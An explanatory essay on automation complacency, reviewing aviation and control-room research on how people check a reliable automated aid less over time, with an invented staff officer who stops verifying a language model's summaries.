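# Complacency from reliable AI aids: how months of correct output weaken trained checking

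## What changes when an aid is almost always right

Automation complacency means watching or checking an automated aid less than one should, typically after the aid has worked well for a long time. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Aviation researchers took up the problem early because an autopilot can fly most of a flight, but the pilots must still notice when it goes wrong. The same problem arises wherever a person is responsible for work that a machine mostly does, which now includes offices where people approve summaries drafted by a language model. A course can teach those people to check the summaries, but months of correct output can undo that training.

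In an invented case, a brigade staff officer finishes a course on using a language model to summarise incoming reports. The course's one firm rule is to open every source a summary cites and check the summary against it. In her first week she does this for all five summaries she receives each day. By the sixth week she opens a source only when a sentence looks odd. After three months she has handled more than three hundred summaries, all of them correct, and she opens almost no sources, although the rule still applies and she remembers it. Then a summary lists a bridge as open to heavy vehicles, when the engineers' report it cites sets a limit of thirty tonnes. She passes the summary on, and a planner routes tanks over the bridge.

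### Less than what standard?

Complacency here means checking an automated aid too little, so that its failures can go unnoticed. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), gives a working definition in three parts: a person has the job of monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance observably suffers.

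If the brigade had given the checking to another section, the officer's unopened sources would not be her lapse. The standard matters more, because there are several to choose from. Her course required her to check every source in every summary. Another possible standard is the normative checking rate, the amount of checking an ideal operator would do given how often the aid errs, how much harm an error does and how much effort a check takes. That rate might be one source in ten, or every source for bridges and none for the weather. Two people can agree on what the officer does each morning and still disagree about whether she is complacent, because they hold her to different standards.

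Requiring an observable effect bases the definition on behaviour rather than guesses about someone's state of mind. But the summaries were right for three months, so nothing suffered, and on a strict reading the officer became complacent only on the morning of the bridge, although her habits had not changed for weeks. A commander who wants to know about complacency before the tanks set off needs the looser wording, which requires only that failures *can* slip past. He also needs a way to see the risk, such as a seeded error. This is a known mistake that someone places in the work on purpose, to measure or maintain checking, and removes before anyone uses the product.

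### Watching, checking and deciding

Monitoring means watching an automated process for signs that it has failed. The officer is monitoring when she notices that one battalion's reports have stopped appearing in the model's summaries. Monitoring works only if failure leaves a sign. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, describe a five-minute radar processing failure at the Miami air traffic control centre in May of that year. The warning that should have told controllers of a frozen display also failed, and their screens still looked normal. A wrong summary in fluent prose is similarly hard to detect because it reads like a correct one.

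Checking, or verifying, an output means comparing it with independent information before accepting it. *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations* (Barnhart, Billings and colleagues, 1975) discusses a pilot who ran out of fuel five miles short of his home airfield in Ohio. It suggests that an investigator ask, among many other things, whether he had verified the fuel gauges by looking into the tanks. Looking into the tanks is a check because what he sees there doesn't depend on the gauges. The officer does the same thing when she opens the engineers' report. If she asks the model whether its summary is accurate, she is relying on the same source again, like a pilot rereading the gauges.

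Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Suppose the officer must recommend one of two supply routes. She has the road reports on her desk, but she asks the model which route is better and forwards its answer without reading the reports. Automation bias concerns how she reaches a decision, while complacency concerns how closely she watches or checks the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. They report both in experts as well as novices, so the officer need not be lazy or inexperienced.

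Two kinds of mistake follow. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. For example, the model marks urgent items in red but leaves a report of a new minefield in black, and the officer does nothing about it. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid, as with the bridge. A staff that guards only against commission errors will open the sources a summary cites, but won't see a report the summary left out. To catch that omission, they have to look through the incoming reports themselves, which takes longer.

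Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person expects the aid to do its work. Calibration is how closely a person's reliance on an aid matches the aid's reliability. An officer is poorly calibrated if they forward everything from a model that errs weekly, or if they redo a nearly perfect model's work by hand.

Good calibration is hard because the officer gathers less evidence as she checks less. Say she compared ninety of her three hundred summaries with their sources, most of them in the first month, and found no errors. She counts the others as correct because nobody complained. If the model got one summary in a hundred wrong, at random, it would still pass ninety checks in a row about four times in ten. At five summaries a day, that error rate means a wrong summary roughly every four working weeks. Her clean record is evidence of a good aid, but it cannot distinguish a model that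 never errs from one that errs monthly. Relying on that record also assumes constant reliability, meaning a success rate that stays the same over time. Under variable reliability, the rate changes, perhaps because the incoming reports have changed in kind, and her early checks may not reflect how well the model performs now.

People do not always rely less on an aid after seeing it fail. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes simple computer experiments by Victor Riley. Students had to sort characters into letters and numbers, and could hand the job to an automated system that was right either 50 or 90 per cent of the time. About 35 per cent used it under normal conditions and 50 per cent under high workload, and the share did not fall after the system failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout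 its failure period. Sorting characters is very different from staff work, and most of the pilots did not persist. Still, the students' reliance was poorly calibrated, because it responded to their workload and not to the system's failures.

### Tiredness, lost skill and trust

Errors can also go uncaught for several reasons other than complacency, and these call for different remedies. Kaber and Endsley, whom Gawron quotes, list four problems that arise when people move from doing a task to supervising it: complacency, loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), the vigilance decrement, and the decay of manual skill. The last two are easy to mistake for complacency.

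The vigilance decrement is the decline of attention during a single watch. Two hours into a dull night, a sentry misses movement he would have caught in the first ten minutes, even without an automated aid. Rest or relief restores his attention. The officer passed along the bridge error in the first summary of the morning, after a night's sleep, so a break would not have helped. Her checking had weakened over weeks and did not recover overnight.

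Incident data support distinguishing complacency from other monitoring failures. Jones and Endsley (also reviewed by Gawron) sorted 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 by how pilots or controllers had lost track of the situation. Failure to monitor was the biggest problem. Among its causes, they counted lapses of vigilance separately from over-reliance on automation, and found that distraction by other tasks was more common than either. Voluntary reports are a skewed sample and people are imperfect judges of why they missed something, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. But a safety office that attributed all of these monitoring failures to complacency would have misclassified most of them.

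Complacency means that a person stops checking, which is different from losing the ability to check. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, lists complacency and a reduced ability to return to manual control as separate possible effects of cockpit automation. Ordering the officer to check everything tomorrow would show whether she has lost the skill. If she opens the engineers' report and spots the weight limit, she still has the skill and had stopped using it. If she reads the report and no longer knows what the load classification means, she has lost the skill she needs to carry out the order. Complacency can lead to this loss, because an officer who goes a year without reading source reports gets no practice in reading them.

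High trust is the easiest thing to confuse with complacency, partly because Kaber and Endsley describe complacency as over-trust. But an officer can trust the model completely and still open every source, because standing orders require it or because she has always worked that way. She is not complacent, because her checking has not changed. A colleague may distrust the model and check nothing because he has forty summaries to clear before noon. In a survey of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use it, and they report large differences between individuals.

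Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tried to measure the attitude directly with a twenty-item questionnaire on "complacency potential", which included statements about such things as cash machines and bank tellers. Prinzel and colleagues gave it to forty students who had to monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. According to Gawron, those who scored high were worse at the monitoring, which suggests that the attitude matters. But they were also worse at one of the manual tasks, keeping a marker on target, where there was no automation to over-trust. Their scores also correlated closely with scores for everyday absent-mindedness (0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the questionnaire may be measuring general inattention. It is therefore not a safe way to find out who on a staff has stopped checking a particular model, which requires looking at how they check its output.

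### How aviation got the word

In November 1973 a small group of pilots, flight surgeons, psychologists and engineers began to meet under the auspices of NASA's Ames Research Center. They were dissatisfied with "pilot error" as an explanation of accidents because it didn't explain why the pilot had erred. In the working paper that resulted, Barnhart and colleagues proposed coding each incident by the behaviour that had gone wrong and the factors surrounding it. Monitoring of aircraft systems was one of six behaviours. They listed fatigue, boredom and overload among the psychological factors, but not complacency. They also warned investigators against taking a bad outcome as "obvious" evidence of an error, since a pilot who ran out of fuel might have planned badly or might have had gauges that read high.

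NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from anyone in aviation, opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Billings and colleagues already saw in them human-factors problems that came with growing automation. The system defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Parasuraman and Manzey trace this definition to 1976. Investigators soon used the word more widely, and the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) include a paper called "Complacency - It Kills, and Data Without Tears".

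The definition had a serious weakness as a code for incidents, because a flight recorder does not record self-satisfaction. An investigator who finds that nobody noticed the aircraft losing altitude can infer that the crew were complacent, then give complacency as the reason nobody noticed. This reasoning is circular, and no finding could count against it.

Earl Wiener, a University of Miami scholar, gave a talk to the Flight Safety Foundation in 1981 titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?", according to Aerossurance's *Complacency*. AviationPros' *Only the Paranoid Survive* credits him with a "complacency paradox", in which the experience, training and knowledge that should prevent accidents also contribute to complacency. Both articles quote the paradox secondhand, and given the talk's title, Wiener may have cited it in order to doubt it. He called for experiments to show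 whether people monitor reliable automation less well and what the consequences are. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) later reported what they described as the first empirical evidence of those consequences.

### Three views of the decline

Experiments did not settle the argument over the word "complacency". On one view, reliability itself causes complacency, because people pay less attention to an aid after a long run of correct output and do especially badly the first time it fails, which researchers call the first-failure effect. On another, the officer is often right to check less, since hundreds of good summaries are a reason to spend her morning on something else, and a standard that ignores them is a poor one. Critics of the term say it mislabels the effects of workload and organisation. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an aviation safety reference, reports their complaint that the word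 replaces one big term with another and gives an illusion of understanding.

The three views make different predictions about staff who use a mostly accurate model every day. They disagree about whether checking keeps declining over months or levels off, and whether the effects of training last as staff gain experience with the model. They also disagree about whether findings from cockpits and control rooms apply to language models, and about what keeps staff checking on the job.

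## The view that reliability itself breeds complacency

On this view, the officer stopped opening sources because the summaries kept being right. This could happen even if she wasn't lazy, tired or badly led, because every correct summary made the next check seem less worthwhile. A more accurate model would have made the problem worse by giving her even fewer reminders that it could be wrong.

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America turned this idea into a testable prediction. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's concept of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms an attitude to a device on first meeting it, and the attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Langer thought that routine, repetition and extremes of workload encouraged this, and pilots of automated aircraft experience all three. In *Adaptive Automation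 and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) therefore expected people to monitor an aid less well if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. They also expected the two groups to perform equally well at first and the gap between them to grow over time.

### Three tasks on one screen

The participants worked on a simplified computer flight simulation with three tasks in separate windows. They did the first two by hand throughout, using a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, while pumps occasionally stopped working. The third task was to monitor the engine using four gauges whose pointers normally wobbled around the middle of the scale. Now and then a pointer shifted away from the middle, which meant a malfunction, and an automated monitor was supposed to catch it.

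When the automated monitor worked, a red light came on and the computer cleared the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. A correct press immediately returned the pointer to the middle. If the participant did nothing, the fault cleared after ten seconds.

Each ten-minute block contained sixteen malfunctions at unpredictable moments. In the constant-reliability condition, the automated monitor detected fourteen of them (87.5 per cent) in every block for half of the participants and nine (56.25 per cent) for the other half. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives the lower level as 52 per cent, but nine out of sixteen is 56.25 per cent, which is also the figure in Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002).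 In the variable condition, the monitor switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Both conditions left participants an average of four and a half faults per block to find, so the variable group did not get more practice at finding them.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the full study as *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. It put forty people through four half-hour sessions in two experiments. When all three tasks were running, people whose aid had constant reliability detected 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for people whose aid had variable reliability. The difference was substantial after about twenty minutes under automation. In the second experiment, engine monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly every failure with either kind of aid.

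The 1992 report gives results for twenty-four people in ten-minute blocks. The two groups did not differ reliably in the first block, but they did in each of the next eleven. After the fourth block, the variable group was detecting more than 80 per cent of failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters shut off the automated monitor to imitate a catastrophic failure. The constant group then improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

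Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues could rule out several mundane explanations. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they did every task by hand during practice. They also responded equally fast, so neither was trading accuracy for speed. The variable group did not watch the gauges at the expense of tracking or fuel management. According to Prinzel, a 1997 replication by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found the same contrast between an aid that was always 87.5 per cent reliable and one that alternated between the two levels.

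These detection rates cover only the faults that the aid missed, so they understate the share that the person and the aid caught together. If the rates of 33 and 82 per cent hold at both levels of reliability, an aid that catches fourteen faults out of sixteen gives a combined total of about 92 per cent with an inattentive person and about 98 with an attentive one. With an aid that catches only nine, the totals are about 71 and 92 per cent. Poor monitoring therefore does little harm while the aid is good, and much more once the aid gets worse. The brigade would see few ill effects from the officer's habits as long as the model stayed accurate.

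The experiment also does not show that people do better without an aid. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave people in a similar flight simulation an alarm system for one of their three tasks, with a reliability between 68.75 and 93.75 per cent. Every group with alarms did better on that task than a group working by hand, and the most reliable alarms helped most. These results are compatible with the view that reliability breeds complacency, which is about whether people will find the faults that the aid misses.

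### One failure in half an hour

Even the better of the two constant aids failed twice every ten minutes, which no airline would accept in an engine monitor. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real service by having the automation fail once in a thirty-minute session, in either the first ten minutes or the last ten. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual watch-keeping task.

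People doing all three tasks were worse at catching the single failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control, and fewer of them caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. People who monitored only the engine caught it equally well at either time. This fits the 1993 finding that people neglect the aid only when other work competes for their attention.

But performance on the simple watch-keeping task also declined from early to late, even though participants had no other work to do. That looks like the vigilance decrement, which may also explain some of the late misses in the three-task group. The experiment therefore shows clearly that people can miss an isolated failure of an otherwise faultless aid, but it is weaker evidence that the aid's good record caused the misses. The officer missed the bridge at the start of a working day, and a half-hour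 session can't show the effect of three months of mornings when the aid was right.

### Professionals, and where they look

The evidence suggests that professional experience does not prevent complacency, even though years in a job teach people more than practice on a laboratory task. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey report that researchers have found the effect in experienced pilots, and conclude that simple practice does not remove it. However much pilots have flown, they have no experience of catching automation failures if their automation has always worked.

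In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of airspace where pilots and controllers share decisions. An automated aid pointed out conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to find it than when they worked without the aid.

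The researchers also recorded the controllers' eye movements. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who found it. This is direct evidence that their attention had moved away from the raw information, whereas a missed conflict alone could have many other causes, such as a misjudged speed or a slow decision.

Making the gauges easier to see did not eliminate poor monitoring in two 1997 experiments. In the original flight simulation, the gauges had their own window, and a person busy with the joystick might not have looked over. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, but people still monitored poorly when the aid's reliability was constant. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, Duley, Westerman and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone following the target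 was also looking at the gauges. Participants still missed faults that the automation had failed to catch.

So a person can fail to look, as some of the controllers did, or can look without taking in what is there. Counting clicks can't distinguish the second failure from a proper check. If the officer opens the engineers' report, glances down it for something she already expects to find, and closes it, the computer will log a check even though she may have missed the thirty-tonne limit. To know whether she is checking properly, someone has to find out whether she would notice an error.

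### The first time it goes wrong

As far as the officer knew, the error about the bridge was the model's first. The first-failure effect concerns this moment, when users most strongly expect the aid to be right and have had no practice dealing with its errors.

People who have just lost a useful aid, such as a map, will naturally do worse than they did with it, so that drop alone doesn't demonstrate complacency. An experimenter needs to show that they also do worse than people who never had the aid, or worse than they themselves do at later failures.

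Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared wrong advice with missing advice in a simulation of process control, the kind of work done in a plant control room. Participants diagnosed faults with an aid that was right several times in a row. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group never had an aid. Both failures hurt performance, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice, which mostly slowed people down.

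According to that result, the officer's commission error over the bridge is the more dangerous kind, but omissions still call for care. If the model returned no summary, she would notice and read the reports herself, whereas she would see no sign that a summary had left out one report about a minefield. That leaves her worse placed than someone whose aid has visibly stopped giving advice.

In another process-control experiment, *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, participants faced several routine faults, then one that coincided with the failure of a diagnostic aid. A second failure came shortly afterwards. The first failure significantly impaired people's diagnosis and handling of the fault. The experimenters stressed engagement and accountability in some participants' instructions to make them more attentive, but the groups differed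 little. This leaves open whether longer and better training would do more than instructions.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports the experiment closest to the officer's own work. In a simulated battle, eighteen people chose which enemy target to engage and which friendly unit should engage it. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended a decision. Good advice made people faster. Their decisions were 89 per cent accurate without an aid, but only 70 per cent accurate when the aid's advice was wrong.

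These people had enough information to do better, since they could reach 89 per cent on their own. Wrong advice led them away from answers they would otherwise have found. When the aids were 80 per cent reliable, the higher of the two levels tested, errors by aids that recommended a decision did more harm than errors by an aid that only organised information. If the result carries over, a language model that tells the officer which supply route to take is of the riskier type.

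Still, the study by Rovira and colleagues is weak evidence for a *first*-failure effect. An aid that is 80 per cent reliable is wrong one time in five, so participants met wrong advice repeatedly, and the average includes every instance. The study shows that people make errors by following an imperfect aid, but not how much of the harm comes from the first failure.

Elsewhere the effect was small or absent. In *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task With and Without Computer Aiding*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave participants an aid that announced possible conflicts between aircraft and made it fail twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. They expected participants to miss the conflicts. Prinzel reports that participants responded more slowly to the first failure than to the second but did not show the predicted failures of detection. The slower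 first response is a mild form of the effect, and whether it matters depends on how much time is available to respond.

The 1992 results do not fit the usual description of a first-failure effect either, which suggests that a person is surprised once, learns to be careful, and recovers. In the flight simulation, the constant group did about as well as the variable group in the first block but poorly after that, even though the aid failed in every block. The better aid failed twenty times before the experimenters shut it off, and the worse one seventy times, yet people kept missing the failures.

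This is probably because people learn from a failure only if they notice it. Someone who missed the off-centre pointer saw a green light, and the gauge was back to normal ten seconds later, so to them the aid had not failed. Similarly, the officer would have counted the wrong summary as correct if the planner had routed the tanks another way for some unrelated reason.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which an aid gradually lost reliability without warning and participants had to judge whether it was failing. People who had started with a 90 per cent reliable aid needed to see a larger decline before they reported a failure than people who had started with a less reliable one, and the difference was still there after a hundred trials. This is consistent with the idea that a good record makes people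 slow to change their minds. But both groups needed less of a decline the longer they monitored, so over those hundred trials at least, time spent with the aid made people better at noticing that it had changed.

### How attention moves away from the aid

The experiments suggest a mechanism that begins with competing work. Participants in the flight simulation monitored the engine well when it was their only task, because nothing else needed their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore make multiple-task load a condition of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The officer has five summaries to handle in a morning and several other things to finish by noon. An officer who only had to check summaries should keep checking them carefully for much longer.

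People also direct their attention to whatever seems to need it. Another experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* shows how this can help. When the computer took over one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes, people generally did better at their remaining manual tasks. For example, they tracked the target more accurately when the computer was managing the fuel or monitoring the gauges. Automation is meant to free attention for other work, and it would free very little if users had to watch the automated task as closely as before.

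The same participants also had to note any odd behaviour by the automation and report it afterwards. They reported half of the deviations in automated tracking, 40 per cent of those in automated monitoring and only a quarter of those in automated fuel management. They may have forgotten some deviations, since the experimenters did not ask after every block, but they still missed many while supervising the automated tasks.

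The officer also faces no penalty when she first skips a source. The summary is correct that day, and she has saved perhaps ten minutes that she can spend on a briefing her commander will certainly read. She sees that benefit immediately, but she cannot see the slightly greater chance of passing on an error. If the summary had been wrong, she probably would not have found out that day.

So she skips another source the next morning, and the same thing happens. Parasuraman and Manzey include this loop in the integrated model at the end of their review. In the model, a person's general readiness to rely on automation combines with properties of the aid, such as reliability and consistency, and of the situation, such as workload, to bias attention. The person then samples less of the raw information or processes it less carefully. As long as the aid is right, nothing bad happens, and the person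 becomes even readier to rely on it. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people stop taking a precaution after skipping it many times without harm.

The model links complacency and automation bias through a shift in attention. The officer who doesn't notice that a battalion has vanished from the summaries and the officer who forwards the AI's choice of route both give too little weight to information available to them. The two cases differ in the kind of aid and the kind of mistake. In the model, a person can look at a display while thinking about something else, which is why looking at a gauge is not enough.

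When people notice a failure, they trust the aid less and start checking again. The effect may not last, since Prinzel reports from studies of how people come to trust machines that trust recovers if no further failure occurs. After the bridge, the officer will probably open every engineers' report for a while, but the model predicts that her checking will fall again if the next hundred summaries are correct.

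A person can become complacent without feeling pleased with the aid. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, simulated an operator on a computer, using simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with experience. Their central idea is that people learn from doing nothing as well as from acting. Each time the aid deals with a fault, the simulated operator sees the display and makes no response, which strengthens the link between that display and not responding. When the aid fails, the display looks much as it did before, so the simulated operator does nothing out of habit.

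With one learning process, the simulation reproduced the basic decline in monitoring, the difference between constant and variable reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the improvement that follows when the operator gets the task back from time to time. It doesn't assume a self-satisfied operator, so it avoids the circularity of the old definition of complacency as self-satisfaction. Because Farrell and Lewandowsky designed their model to explain existing findings, its success shows that learned inaction *could* produce the pattern, but it isn't separate evidence that people work this way.

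If people in the constant group had been moving their attention from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel pumps, as the attention explanation holds, they should have tracked and pumped better than the variable group, but they did not. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues treated this as a strength, because it showed that the variable group had not neglected its other tasks. The lack of a difference may mean that the manual tasks were too easy to benefit from more effort, or that the measures were too noisy to show a benefit. Or, as the learning model implies, people may have simply stopped responding to the gauges without moving their attention anywhere useful.

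### Weak points in the evidence

Thackray and Touchstone's null result is a problem for this view because it came from a long session with a mostly reliable aid. Prinzel reports that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh offered two explanations: the session was too short, and participants had only one task. The first is hard to accept, because the session lasted two hours and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found their own effect after about twenty minutes. The second is much more plausible, since their own participants also monitored well when monitoring was their only task. But it limits the claim to people who have something else to attend to while they use the aid.

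That condition is easy to meet on a brigade staff. But it means the aid's reliability is only part of the cause, and a commander could change the other part by changing the officer's workload.

The view's name also overstates the result of the 1993 experiment, which suggests that complacency comes from constant reliability and depends little on how high that reliability is. People whose aid was 56.25 per cent reliable monitored as badly as those whose aid was 87.5 per cent reliable, which Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues themselves found surprising. Monitoring differed according to whether the aid's reliability stayed the same. Even an aid that missed seven faults in sixteen led people to stop catching them when it did so block after block.

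Results from later experiments conflict with the null result. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots at three levels of reliability and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. May, Molloy and Parasuraman had also reported in 1993 that people detected more failures when the aid was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working by hand. On balance, these results suggest that reliability itself has some effect. The size of that effect is uncertain, and the original experiment compared only two levels of reliability, with few people at each.

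In the officer's case, there is almost no difference between reliability and constancy. An aid that is right every time anyone checks is also constant, because its accuracy never appears to vary. Three hundred correct summaries gave her both, so observing her behaviour could not show which one weakened her checking.

Trust is less closely linked to poor monitoring than the theory first suggested. If reliability breeds complacency by building trust, then people who say they trust an aid more should monitor it less. Bailey and Scerbo found such a relationship in 2007. But Prinzel notes that Singh and colleagues found only a modest relationship between complacency potential and poor monitoring. Lee and Moray found that people also weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in doing the job themselves.

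This is less damaging than it might seem, because neither the attention loop nor the learning model depends on the officer reporting high trust. She could sincerely say that the model is fallible and that everyone should check it, and still have learned over three months that nothing happens when she doesn't check.

The short time participants spent with the aid is a more serious limit. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants used it for a total of two hours and Molloy and Parasuraman's for thirty minutes in a session, while the officer had used hers for three months. Both the integrated model and the learning model suggest that the decline should continue with more experience, at least until it reaches some floor. An experiment of a few hours can't establish that, and the studies that brought people back for several sessions have to be weighed separately. People in a laboratory also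 know that the session will end soon and that no real aircraft will crash.

Failure rates also differ. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the automated engine monitor missed twelve faults an hour, while a model that errs once in a hundred summaries would give the officer about one error a month. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even with an aid that was 99 to 100 per cent reliable. That is a reasonable guess, and the single-failure experiment of 1996 is some evidence for it. But people are bad at spotting very rare events with or without a machine's help, so some of what looks like complacency at such rates might be the difficulty of finding one error in a hundred.

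A last difficulty is that the experimenters did not say how often participants should look at the gauges. They told participants that the computer would handle the engine monitoring, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed. A participant who glanced over every half-minute might have been obeying the first instruction and breaking the second, or might have struck a sensible balance between them. A detection rate of 33 per cent shows that this participant missed many failures, but it cannot show that they looked too seldom unless someone first works out how often a sensible person would have looked.

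## The view that checking less is rational

In the flight simulation, a fault that the automated monitor missed stayed on the gauge for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every thirty seconds, and never misread them, would catch about one such fault in three, the same rate as the people whose aid had constant reliability. To match the 82 per cent caught by the group whose aid varied in reliability, that person would have to look about every twelve seconds, or fifty times in ten minutes instead of twenty. The thirty extra glances would catch roughly two more faults, but each glance would take the person's eyes off the tracking and fuel tasks.

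The experimenters did not specify how much harm a missed fault does or how much effort a glance takes, so their results can't settle whether catching two faults is worth thirty glances. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), and Moray returned to it in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003). They argued that the experiments showed that people missed failures, but did not show that they watched less than they should.

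### Why a good monitor misses things

The argument starts from limited attention. A person can look closely at only one thing at a time, so looking at the engine means looking away from something else. Likewise, if each check takes the officer ten minutes, checking five summaries takes fifty minutes of her morning that she can't spend on other work.

This view also assumes that a source deserves attention in proportion to how often it shows something new and important. A pilot, for example, looks at the altimeter more often during a descent than in level cruise. An aid that never failed would need no checking, because a check could never reveal anything to act on, and an aid that rarely fails needs little. On this assumption, a sensible person would check an aid somewhat less after learning that it is reliable.

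Economists have reached a similar conclusion. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) sought to explain why so many people were unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They modelled people who plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. These people are unprepared for a situation when it is improbable, when the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and when each person gains by acting as others do. The case of the officer's bridge meets at least the first two conditions. Errors are rare, and forwarding summaries every morning doesn't prepare the officer to telephone the engineers about a weight limit.

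Even an ideal operator will therefore miss some failures. A guard who walks a fence once an hour will miss a ten-minute intrusion between rounds, even if hourly rounds are as frequent as they should be. A miss alone does not prove complacency. An experimenter has to show that the person checked less often than an ideal operator would have.

Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" did harm. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

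This argument concerns what would count as evidence, and people may still watch too little. The 1993 results give some reason to think they do. The aid missed the same number of faults on average for both groups, yet the group whose aid varied in reliability found far more of them. Unless a variable aid needs much closer watching than a constant one, at least one group was far from the ideal amount of watching. The variable group might have been watching too much, but its tracking and fuel management did not suffer. The extra watching may still have taken effort that the experimenters did not account for.

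### Complacent, sceptical or eutactic

Moray calls operators complacent if they sample a source less often than the ideal, sceptical if they sample it more often, and "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered, if they sample it at about the ideal rate. An officer who opens every source behind every weather summary may be sceptical in this sense, although her instructor would call her conscientious. The terms describe only how often someone checks, so a eutactic officer can still pass on a wrong summary, and a complacent one can go years without doing so if her model is good or she is lucky.

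The labels are of little use without a way to calculate the ideal rate of checking. For simple displays, the sampling theorem provides one. If the fastest movement in a signal repeats W times a second, sampling it 2W times a second is enough to reconstruct the whole signal. An observer should therefore check a pointer that swings back and forth at most once every twenty seconds every ten seconds. In the 1960s, John Senders found that practised observers looked at fast-moving dials more often than slow ones, roughly in line with the theorem.

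The theorem is hard to use outside such displays. It assumes a limit to how fast the signal can change, but a failure is often a sudden jump. It gives the rate needed to reconstruct every movement of the pointer, but an operator usually needs to know only whether the pointer has left the safe range, and one glance may show which way it is heading. The stakes are not part of the calculation, so the rate would be the same for a reactor gauge and an office thermometer that moved equally fast. The theorem is also hard to apply to text, because the officer could not reconstruct the morning's fifth summary from any number of checks on the first four, whereas a pointer's current position helps predict where it will be a second later.

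Researchers can instead assign a penalty to each way of dividing attention and look for the lowest. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. The findings do not fully support either side. People with a constant, highly reliable aid monitored less efficiently than they could have, so they were not eutactic. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

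The model also gave the same optimal strategy whatever the aid's reliability. This seems to contradict the premise that a reliable source needs less sampling, but the two may be compatible. An aid that misses one fault in eight and one that misses nearly half both make so many errors that, when a look takes only a second or so, it may be best to check either one as often as the person can. The premise matters more when errors are rare and checks are slow, as they are for the officer.

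### A checking rate for the officer

Her decision about a single summary depends on four quantities. Let *e* be the chance that the summary is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. A check saves *e* × *d* × *L* on average, so it is worth making when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches four errors in five, and an uncaught error causes 500 minutes of rework for the staff. Checking then saves time when the error rate is above 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5 per cent. She should check every summary of this kind if the model is wrong more often than that, and none if it is wrong less often, in which case her normative checking rate is zero. In this simple version, an intermediate rate such as one in ten makes sense only if some summaries are riskier or more important than others.

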